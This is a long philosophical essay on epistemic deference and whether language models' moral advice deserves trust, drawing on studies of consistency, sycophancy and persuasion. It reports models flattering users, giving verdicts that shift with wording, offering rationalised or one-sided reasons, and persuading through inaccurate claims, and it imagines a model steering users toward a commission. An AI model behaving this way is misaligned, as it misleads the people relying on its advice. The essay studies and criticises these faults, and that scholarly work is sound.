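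This also weakens one of Lackey's proposals. She says we would do better than preemption if we followed an authority except when we know, or are certain, that the authority is wrong. The rule about knowledge would work, but nobody can apply it perfectly. The rule about certainty works only if people's certainty is a better guide than the authority on the questions where they rely on it, and the contestants who refuse to switch may feel quite certain.

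Lackey also worries about what happens after you discover that an authority was bad. If you have spent years ignoring other evidence, you won't have looked for any, listened to opposing views, or drawn your own conclusions. When you reject the authority, you have almost nothing left to go on. Someone who had weighed the pastor's claims against her own experience would at least still have that experience to rely on.

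### Experts who advise and explain

Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest of what we know. Jurors already do this, since they hear experts for both sides and have to reach their own verdict. There would be little point in having jurors if an expert's word settled the matter.

In another of Lackey's examples, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her, without describing the test results. Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't flatly assert it as his doctor, because she can't answer his questions. If we wanted only authority from experts, "because I'm an authority" would be a good answer. An adviser also has to explain things, listen to people's concerns, and deal with objections. Lackey thinks we can often recognize these abilities even when we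 can't tell which of two disagreeing experts is right.

Someone can explain clearly and listen patiently and still be wrong. Lackey accepts that an adviser must also be reliable, but this returns us to the original problem of telling who is reliable. Her model works best when the explanation lets you check the conclusion yourself. In an earlier paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she took a less sweeping position, arguing that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace our own with them.

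Christoph Jäger also thinks an authority can do more than supply correct answers. In *Epistemic Authority* (2022), he requires an authority to be substantially better placed than you, so someone who is right 80 percent of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. On his fuller definition, you must also correctly believe that the authority is able and willing to help you reach your intellectual goals. If your goal is to understand why you should keep a promise, an authority who only gives you verdicts isn't much help, however accurate she is.

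Jäger's earlier article *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption gives especially poor results when you and the authority already agree. Suppose you think you should sell the laptop to your uncle because you promised, and a wise friend tells you she agrees for the same reason. Under preemption, you should now believe it because she does and stop relying on the promise. That would make your belief worse in an important way, because you would give up the reason you understood. Dormandy's *Epistemic Authority* (2017) argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't base it on them loses justification for holding it.

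Grundmann replies that understanding can come after belief. You first believe the expert, then practise reasoning about the question without letting your own conclusions affect your belief. If you regularly reach the expert's answers, you have become an expert yourself and can rely on your own reasoning. Students do much the same when they check their answers against those at the back of a textbook. This is a good reply for people who do the practice, but not for people who stop once they have the answer.

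### Artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald has written about whether AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, associates him with the kind of view on which an authority is someone in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so a system might qualify without having beliefs or meaning to communicate anything. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, disagrees, arguing that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise.

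A source's accountability matters when it is your evidence that the source is reliable. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and you can take that into account. But if you already know that a source is right 90 percent of the time, its track record is a reason to defer to it even if no one can hold it accountable. A GPS can't be held responsible for a bad route, but you would still be foolish to ignore its directions in a city you had never visited.

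Lange thinks that some AI systems may be authorities, but that the objections to preemption are even stronger for them than for people. He gives three reasons:

- Because a system is usually right and its workings are opaque, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they have noticed. They then give up their own reasons even when it never took those reasons into account.
- AI systems can shape what people see and read. A person whose sources of information all come through such systems may find it hard to notice that they are misleading her, much like a member of an isolated community.
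- A system may return a verdict without reasons. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has nothing to put in its place.

The first point matters most because it means users may think they are in the second row of the table when they are in the first. The third fits diagnostic software better than chatbots. Lange says that AI systems don't show hesitation or accessible reasoning, but a chatbot will readily express doubt and give reasons for almost anything. Those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

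Lange therefore recommends treating a system's output as one reason among others. He says you should withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area where the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority gives a conflicting answer, or if you have reasons that plausibly didn't factor into the system's output. Otherwise, you should defer. He believes few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

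Lange's position is closer to Grundmann's than the labels suggest. Both expect you to defer by default, and both make an exception when you know something the authority doesn't. But Grundmann would have you set aside reasons the authority has already considered, while Lange wants you to keep using them, partly so that you stay alert enough to notice when the system fails. Staying alert could justify a small loss of accuracy from counting some reasons twice.

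### When nobody can check the record

All of this assumes that you can tell who the better judge is. Lackey, quoting Sarah McGrath, notes that there is no independent check on who is an expert on moral questions. You may therefore have only your own answers to compare with an adviser's.

Suppose you get 60 percent of hard moral questions right, and you score advisers by how often they agree with you. An adviser who is always right will score 60 percent. One who is right 90 percent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to yours, will score 58 percent, and one who tosses a coin will score 50 percent. An adviser who works out what you already think and repeats it will score 100 percent. Scoring by agreement therefore gives good advisers only slightly higher scores than one who guesses, and gives the highest score to a flatterer.

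Testing advisers on easy questions works better, as Howell's remarks about checking records suggest. If you are right about 95 percent of those questions, the perfect adviser will agree with you 95 percent of the time, the 90 percent adviser 86 percent and the coin-tosser 50 percent. The flatterer will still agree every time unless you hide your own view. Even then, an adviser who knows that cruelty is wrong may be no good at deciding whether to tell a dying man about his son's arrest, and you can't check that by asking more easy questions.

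If you don't know how reliable an adviser is, you should give its word less weight and your own judgement relatively more. Suppose you think there is an even chance that it is right 90 percent of the time and an even chance that it is no better than a coin flip. On its word alone, you should give its verdict a probability of 0.70. If your own judgement is independent and right 60 percent of the time, that probability should rise to 0.78 when you agree with the adviser and fall to 0.61 when you don't. If you think there is only a one in four chance that it is right 90 percent of the time, and it is otherwise no better than a coin flip, then on average it is no more reliable than you are. The track-record argument for preemption no longer applies, and a disagreement should leave you at 0.50.

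Your own 60 percent is also a guess, and you may be a worse judge than you think. Sometimes you can tell that you are. Lackey grants that someone who knows he is bad at recognizing sexism does better to take a good judge's word. Peter could know this about himself without knowing anyone's accuracy rate. He may remember defending several men and later coming to see them as the women had.

He would then be relying on something like Zagzebski's second test, which is whether beliefs taken from an authority survive your reflection. This suits moral questions better than a count of correct answers, because you can look back on advice and ask whether it still seems right. But Lackey points out that someone raised among white supremacists may find that supremacist beliefs survive her reflection very well, because she reflects using beliefs the group gave her. A person who has worked out her moral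 views with the same chatbot for ten years could have a milder form of this problem. When she asks whether its advice has been good, she may be judging it partly by standards she learned from it.

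## Whether a language model's word deserves trust on moral questions

Someone who has worked out her moral views with one chatbot for ten years may be badly placed to judge it, but researchers can examine the model from outside. They can ask whether its output is the kind of thing anyone can take on trust, like a friend's word. They can also test whether its moral verdicts tend to be right, and whether they reflect anything beyond what the user typed. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, if it only repeated a sensible user's opinions, it would usually be right, but the user would learn nothing from it.

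### Whether a model testifies

When your friend tells you to keep your promise, she vouches for what she says. You can ask how she knows, and you can complain if she made it up. Many philosophers build something like this into the definition of testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts require a communicative intention. On a common view, this means the speaker intends her audience to take her words as testimony. An intention is a mental state, and Bell presumes, while granting that nobody can be certain, that current models have none. If so, a model's output, such as "sell it to your uncle", isn't testimony in the strict sense.

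Some philosophers ask for even more when the subject is morality. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks we may follow a person's moral advice once we have established her moral authority, which requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. People with such authority can "stand behind their words". Sparrow adds that we need body language, facial expressions and tone of voice to recognize these qualities. That last requirement seems too strict, because people have long taken moral advice from letters and from books whose authors died centuries ago.

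The rival view treats a model as an instrument. A reliable thermometer's reading justifies you in believing that it is freezing outside, even though the thermometer doesn't vouch for anything. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks models can provide roughly this kind of justification. They reliably pass on information that people have already established, but they don't possess the reasons for it.

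Bell would keep the definition of testimony unchanged and treat a model like a human testifier whenever the comparison helps to answer a question. This is sensible, because the user's main question doesn't depend on the definition. A good enough track record would be a reason to rely on a model, as it is with a GPS, even if nobody vouched for the model's answers.

A greater danger is that users will feel someone has vouched for the advice when nobody has. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds. People normally encounter fluent, responsive language only from other people, so they sense a mind behind the words even when they know they are using a computer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but survives long conversations with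 language models, which they take as a sign that the newer systems are different. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might simply make the illusion stronger.

### The charge of bullshit

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Landes and colleagues extend this argument to moral advice, claiming that deferring to a model is especially inappropriate because statistical likelihoods in language drive its output, with no concern for truth or any other value behind it.

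The charge best fits the first stage of training, when developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At this stage, the model produces "you should keep your promises" because people have written many sentences like it, and it would produce a common falsehood just as readily.

Later stages of training change this somewhat. Developers usually train a model on human feedback, which makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer. More recently, they have also rewarded models for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. A model may not care about truth after such training, but its answers to those problems now depend partly on what is true, because the training favoured correct ones.

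Moral questions benefit least from this, because no program can check whether you should sell the laptop to your uncle. Human raters can say which answer they prefer, but they may prefer it because it is kind or well written. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar suggest collecting many examples of good moral reasoning under a range of sensible moral theories, training a system to recognize it, and using that system to train models. This would reward what experts consider good reasoning, and that is probably as close to a check as anyone can get.

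A source can be reliable without caring about the truth. A bored station clerk who reads from the correct timetable is a better guide than a friend who cares about getting it right but misremembers. We distrust human bullshitters because people who don't care about the truth rarely check what they say. A model's answers might be connected with the truth in some other way, so calling the model a bullshitter is no substitute for checking how good its answers are.

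### Ratings against a professional ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times Magazine*. Danica Dillion and three co-authors (2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In another study by the same team, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people.

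Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-4. They point out that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with some of the columns in Dillion's study, so they used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of his style. Their raters, who didn't know who had written which advice, found the two about equally useful on a seven-point scale. Raters who had to choose between them picked GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time.

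| Who chose | Share of choices for GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |

Of the three groups, only the people recruited online showed a statistically significant preference. Just 11 experts were assigned to make these choices. In a later experiment with several hundred new participants, those who didn't know the source chose the AI's advice about 54 percent of the time.

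These ratings measure whether advice appeals to readers, not whether it is right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that someone who quickly reads a question and two answers may reject a conclusion that Appiah reached after long and earnest thought. An expert is most valuable when he has noticed something that most people miss, but most of his raters will then disagree with him and probably mark him down for it. An adviser that reliably gave the popular answer would do better in such a study.

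Raters may also respond to the writing. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why various acts are or aren't wrong. Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 the other. Without knowing this, people rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. One pair concerned a man who robs a passerby at gunpoint to buy drugs. Both passages condemned him. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4's passage mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Terwiesch told Scientific American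 that a sufficiently persuasive adviser could also persuade him that its advice was good.

The 900 people who rated GPT-4o's advice would surely have noticed if it had often been cruel or absurd, so their ratings are some evidence that it wasn't. But the ratings can't show whether GPT-4o understands a moral question better than you do when you're stuck on it.

### Tests of consistency

Researchers can check whether a model contradicts itself on moral questions even when they don't know the right answers. If a model answers yes to a question and then no when only the wording has changed, one of the answers must be wrong, assuming that the question has a right answer. Contradictions therefore limit how accurate the model can be. Suppose its answer changes on 30 percent of questions when someone rewords them. At best, it is right under both wordings on the other 70 percent and under one wording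 on the 30 percent that change, so its average accuracy can't be higher than 85 percent.

Several studies have found contradictions of this sort. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold up, because the results partly reflected how researchers had presented the options.

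PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that gave four models and 285 people 13 moral dilemmas, some from real life, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also favored one of the words "yes" and "no" over the other, which people did not. A model with such a bias could give opposite advice about reporting your employer depending on whether you ask "should I report this?" or "should I keep quiet?" Researcher Maximilian Maier told PsyPost that models' high ratings don't mean "that their advice is actually more sound".

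A model can also contradict itself when the wording stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless you pull a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent of the time, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. Two people who each asked once would have about a one in four chance of getting opposite verdicts. Whichever answer is right, at most about 57 percent of GPT-4o's clear verdicts were correct.

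The other model, o1-mini, which reasons longer before answering, answered yes to pulling the lever 99.2 percent of the time. That consistency doesn't show that pulling the lever is right. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, o1-mini answered yes 40.1 percent of the time and no 19.4 percent, and declined to answer in a third of cases. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing him. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show why a single confident answer isn't good evidence of a stable judgement.

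### The case for judging reasoning

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts. 75 percent of the papers compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers, but only 41 percent tested consistency.

They argue that a reference standard is usually the wrong test, because reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. To get a "correct" answer from a divided group, you have to combine its members' judgements. Different ways of combining them give different results, there is no neutral way to choose between them, and the combined judgements may be inconsistent with one another.

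Language models can also misjudge how bad people think actions are, even when they rank those actions in nearly the same order as people do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which two models predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

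Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask models to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society ask of one another. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Reasons are central because they let people predict what the adviser will say next. If a model really recommends your uncle because of the promise, it should also recommend holding the sofa for the stranger you promised it to.

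That only works if the stated reason is what produced the verdict. A model might favour your uncle because you mentioned him first, and then justify its verdict with a fluent paragraph about promises. Although 33 of the 69 papers had models justify their verdicts, none checked whether the reasons given had produced those verdicts.

Almost all the papers also used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for a model and then grading it on the last 1 percent. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In the laptop case, a good adviser might ask whether your uncle has already turned down another one, while a model that answers straight away does so without that information.

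This is a strong argument against scoring models by how well they match a crowd, but testing them for reasonableness instead gives people little reason to defer. Suppose selling to your uncle and selling to the stranger are both reasonable. If you learn that a model is reasonable, you can trust it not to recommend something monstrous, but you still don't know which buyer to choose. To defer to it, you would need evidence that it judges such questions better than you do. A test of reasonableness is more useful to someone who wants good considerations to weigh for herself.

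### Advice that follows the asker

Even an accurate source adds nothing if it gets its answer from you. A thermometer that always showed the temperature you expected would be accurate whenever you guessed well, but its readings would give you no reason to be more confident in your guess.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear, can have this effect on moral advice. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a test for it called ELEPHANT. According to van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), Cheng's team found that models tend to protect users' positive self-image and affirm both sides of moral conflicts. If you ask about the laptop, a model might tell you it is fine to take the better offer. If your uncle describes the same sale, it might tell him that he has every right to feel let down and that you should have kept your word, in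 which case at least one of you has received bad advice.

Van Nuenen tested four inexpensive models on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. He compared each model's reply with the highest-voted comment that was long enough to count as advice. In one post, a man who had saved for eight years resented that he would have to pay for most of a house with his girlfriend, who earned less. He wondered whether to leave her. The top comment called him selfish and said she deserved someone better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings, treated his anxiety as understandable, and suggested that he reflect on his priorities.

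The same pattern appeared across the posts. The human comments used about five times as much language urging or permitting action as language validating the poster's feelings, while the models used roughly four times as much validating language as action language. In 153 posts, at least 70 percent of the comments contained language about leaving, often because of abuse or a threat to someone's safety. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the human commenters did in these posts.

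Forum users vote for blunt advice, and van Nuenen doesn't treat their answers as correct. The models were small or cheap, and he measured their advice by counting kinds of words. The results also show two different faults. The man with the house savings got reassurance he may not have deserved, which is sycophancy. When a model didn't advise a woman to leave an abusive partner, it may have been too cautious rather than telling her what she wanted to hear.

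We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much sycophancy weakens a model's agreement as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 0.50 probability that selling the laptop to the stranger is fine, but you word your question as though it is. Some of the time, the model just follows your wording. Otherwise it judges for itself and is right 80 percent of the time. You can't tell which it has done.

| How often it follows your wording | Probability that selling to the stranger is right if it agrees | If it disagrees |
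|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Half the time | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90 percent of the time | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Always | 0.50 | It never disagrees |

In the second row, the model agrees with you 90 percent of the time if you are right and 60 percent of the time if you are wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that you are right by only 1.5, while an independent adviser's would multiply them by four. But its disagreement is as strong a piece of evidence as an independent adviser's, because it disagrees only when it has judged for itself. If a model that usually reassures you says that you are treating your uncle badly, you should take that seriously.

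An honest model's answer can also reflect your bias. You might mention that your uncle is well off but forget to mention that he stopped looking for a laptop when you promised him yours. The model may then give a sound judgment of the case you described, which is not the case you are in. Asking again from your uncle's point of view would help, provided you include the facts he would mention.

### Millions of users and a few models

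Many chatbot users rely on models from the same few companies, so a moral mistake in those models may mislead millions of people at once. A friend with poor judgement about money and family misleads only the people who ask her, and they probably have other friends who disagree with her.

Shared sources also make agreement less informative. If two independent advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time tell you to sell to your uncle, your odds that selling is right should go from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. But suppose the first adviser is a model and the second is your sister, who is passing on the same model's answer. Your probability should then stay at 0.80, because you have only one adviser's judgement. If she doesn't mention the model, you will probably count its answer twice.

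How similar the models are depends on which ones you compare. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports tests in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family had similar preferences, and on some questions they differed from people in the same direction. For example, they favoured pedestrians over passengers much more strongly than people did. Two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, were exceptions.

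Models from different companies can disagree substantially. When van Nuenen had four of them sort the relationship posts into 70 categories, all four chose the same category for only 17.8 percent of posts. Many of the categories must have been similar, but some of the disagreements mattered. One post came from a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that she spend every weekend with his family. One model classed this as a violation of her boundaries, while the others put it under headings such as family conflict. Yet all four gave advice in the same cautious, reassuring way, so a person who consulted several of them might get different views of her problem without any of them telling her to leave the relationship.

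A more consistent model could lead more people into the same mistake. GPT-4o's divided answers on the trolley problem made it unreliable for any one person, but at least its users would have disagreed with one another. Because o1-mini almost always favored pulling the lever, it would have misled nearly everyone who asked if pulling the lever is wrong. Sycophancy has a different effect, since a model that agrees with everyone leaves people as divided as before but more confident.

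Hila worries that in the longer run, a society that took its moral views from models might rely on arguments that fewer and fewer of its members could reconstruct or correct. Somebody has to keep working out moral conclusions if models only pass on the ones people have already reached.

### When you judge the reasons yourself

Landes and colleagues argue that these doubts matter much less to someone who doesn't defer. If a user changes her mind by judging the model's reasons herself, they consider it "irrelevant" that the model is a bullshitter, because her new belief depends on her own moral judgement. Like Sonja once she has seen the rain, she can keep the belief even if she stops trusting the source.

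Suppose you tell a model that your uncle has stopped looking for a laptop, but you don't see why that matters. Its reply explains that he stopped because he trusted you. Later you learn that the model usually recommends whichever buyer the user mentions first, and you mentioned your uncle first. You can no longer rely on its recommendation, but you can still see that your uncle's trust is a reason to keep your word.

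The same holds if the model's output doesn't count as testimony, if the model contradicts itself tomorrow, or if it generated its reasons after reaching a verdict. These are all grounds for doubting the model's word, but they don't undermine a consideration that you understand and can check. A model can still mislead you through reasons, for instance by giving you only those that support the side you already favoured.

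## When convincing reasons mislead

If the quality of the source stops mattering once you judge its reasons yourself, as Landes and colleagues hold, you can safely take reasons from anyone, including a flatterer. For that to be so, something like the following argument has to work:

1. When reasons convince you, your new belief rests on your own judgement of those reasons.
2. Your judgement accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones, whoever offers them.
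3. So the chance that your new belief is true depends on your judgement and not on the source.
4. So you needn't worry about the source.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second, which treats your judgement as a filter for bad arguments, is doubtful. When Rahij's joke made Sonja think of her statistics, she didn't need a filter, because she went back over her own work and found the mistake. Someone who can't check an argument's conclusion that way can rely only on her sense that the argument is good.

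### How much being convinced shows

Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.50, and a system then argues for it. The system can convince you of 95 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, it would convince you of 95 true and 20 false. So if it convinces you, the claim has a probability of 95/115, or about 0.83.

A more skilful system convinces you of 95 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones. Of the 185 claims you accept, 95 are then true, so being convinced should raise your confidence only from 0.50 to 0.51. You have the same intelligence and standards in both cases, and you may feel equally sure. But your filter is much less effective against the second system, so the second premise is false.

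The source's honesty also matters, because it affects which claims the source argues for. Suppose the skilful system argues only for what it has good grounds to assert, and is right 90 percent of the time. You should then be 90 percent confident in a claim before reading the argument for it, and a convincing argument adds less than a percentage point. Almost all your confidence should come from trust in the system, although it will seem to you to come from the arguments.

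A defender of the safety claim can object that the reason itself supports your belief, regardless of how reliably your feeling of conviction indicates the truth. If you see that your uncle stopped looking for a laptop because he trusted you, you have that reason, however many bad arguments might have fooled you. This is true of reasons you do grasp, but a reason you only seem to grasp can feel the same. Learning that you would also have accepted most false claims is therefore a defeater, much like learning that you had a fever when you worked through the arguments about meat.

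The percentages also vary with the question, and the filter is most reliable for short arguments from facts you already know. Hardly anyone could persuade you that your uncle will be happy to lose the laptop, but a clever source could more easily mislead you with a twelve-step argument about what people owe to relatives and strangers.

### Refusing to be argued into things

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes discovering how poorly he judged arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. Noah's Flood,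 for example, couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

You can use the same trick to find out how easily bad arguments fool you, even if you don't know which ones are bad. If five theories each convince you, and no two of them can both be true, then you have been convinced by at least four false theories.

Alexander decided to ignore unorthodox arguments about ancient history and believe the professors. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness". You can admit that an argument makes complete sense and that you can't answer it, and still not change your mind. He argues that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence that it's true. In the example above, this would be the case if the system convinced you of 95 percent of true claims and 95 percent of false ones.

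The policy protects whatever you already believe, true or false. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves the policy for fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments, though he thinks most people should use it more widely. He also grants that people who never adopt it are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. This is a serious drawback on moral questions. Someone who grew up believing that masters may beat their servants would have used the policy against the first person who argued otherwise, with only her upbringing to rely on where Alexander had professors of archaeology.

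*Experts* (Goldman 2001) offers novices a less drastic option. Goldman thinks Hardwig makes a layperson's trust in experts sound blind, and he asks how a novice could have good reason to believe one of two experts who disagree. She can't use her own opinions on the subject, because she has none or doesn't trust them. But a juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. Goldman also imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. You may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

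He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's, how many other experts agree with each, what people able to assess expertise think of them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Only the first concerns arguments, and a novice who can't tell whether the premises are true may have to judge even those indirectly, by noticing which expert answers objections.

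This indirect sign is useful with people because answering objections to a view usually takes knowledge of the subject. It is less useful with a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not a good answer exists. A user who can't assess the argument therefore has to rely mainly on the other four kinds of evidence, which all concern the source or what others think of its view.

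### Clarity without understanding

People can also stop checking an argument too soon. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that we treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that we have thought about something enough. We need some such signal because nobody can investigate every question fully. But the feeling can occur without understanding, and someone who knows how to produce it can get us to stop before we find the flaws. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, where façades are enough as long as nobody tries to go inside.

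The feeling comes partly from how easily we take something in. In research that Nguyen cites, people were more likely to believe something if it was familiar or printed in a more legible font. Relying on this ease works well when you meet more true statements than false ones. A fuller imitation of understanding also gives you the pleasure of seeing everything fit together, and then lets you explain whatever comes up next. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, and he quotes a flat-earth film-maker who finds the universe "now more manageable". A manipulator can make his explanation neater than an honest one because he doesn't have to fit it to the facts, which are often untidy.

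This makes Hills's six abilities hard to use as a check on yourself. A flat-earther can explain his theory in his own words and apply it to new cases. He doesn't understand the shape of the Earth, because the theory is false, but he can't feel that anything is missing. Suppose a model teaches you over several weeks to see family quarrels as violations of your boundaries. You may be able to explain your uncle's disappointment, your sister's phone calls and your mother's silence in the same terms, and take that for insight. Nguyen points out that bridges built on a bad theory fall down, but moral questions have no such easy test.

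### True reasons on one side only

You can weigh every reason you are given correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten considerations bear on the laptop, five in favour of your uncle and five in favour of the stranger, and each should double the odds for its side. They cancel out and leave you at a probability of 0.50. If a model mentions only the five in favour of the stranger, your odds for the stranger go to 32:1, a probability of 0.97.

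All five reasons are true, and you gave each the weight it deserved. Your mistake was to rely on the model when you assumed that you had heard everything important. If you later learn that the model is worthless as a source, the five reasons are still good ones, but you no longer have grounds for thinking that there is little to be said for your uncle. So even someone who judges every reason for herself usually defers a little to her source about what it has left out.

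If you know that a source would have found five good points for whichever side it favoured, the fact that it found five shouldn't persuade you. Jurors can cope with lawyers who argue this way because they hear from one on each side. A person alone with a chatbot often hears only one side. This can happen without anyone planning it, since a sycophantic model will tend to give reasons for whichever side your wording suggests you prefer.

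### Reasons that didn't produce the verdict

A similar problem arises when a model's explanation leaves out what produced its verdict. Suppose the model recommends the stranger because the company behind it earns a commission, then writes a paragraph about the fair market price. The commission doesn't make the price a worse reason, but a paragraph written to fit a verdict is likely to omit whatever counts against that verdict.

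You also lose a safeguard, because the model would have recommended the stranger however weak the case was. An adviser whose reasons actually settle her verdicts would have said something else if the case had been weak.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how far models can shift people's opinions when told to try. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

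The researchers gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

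More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying a great deal rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

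*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

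| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

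The strongest evidence against the filter is that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely to how far they changed their minds.

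A defender of the safety claim can fairly answer that these people were deferring about the facts, and that nobody has shown they would accept bad reasoning from facts they knew. But the claim then covers only arguments whose factual premises you already know or have checked. Someone who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes won't have checked many of them, though she will probably still feel that the reasons convinced her.

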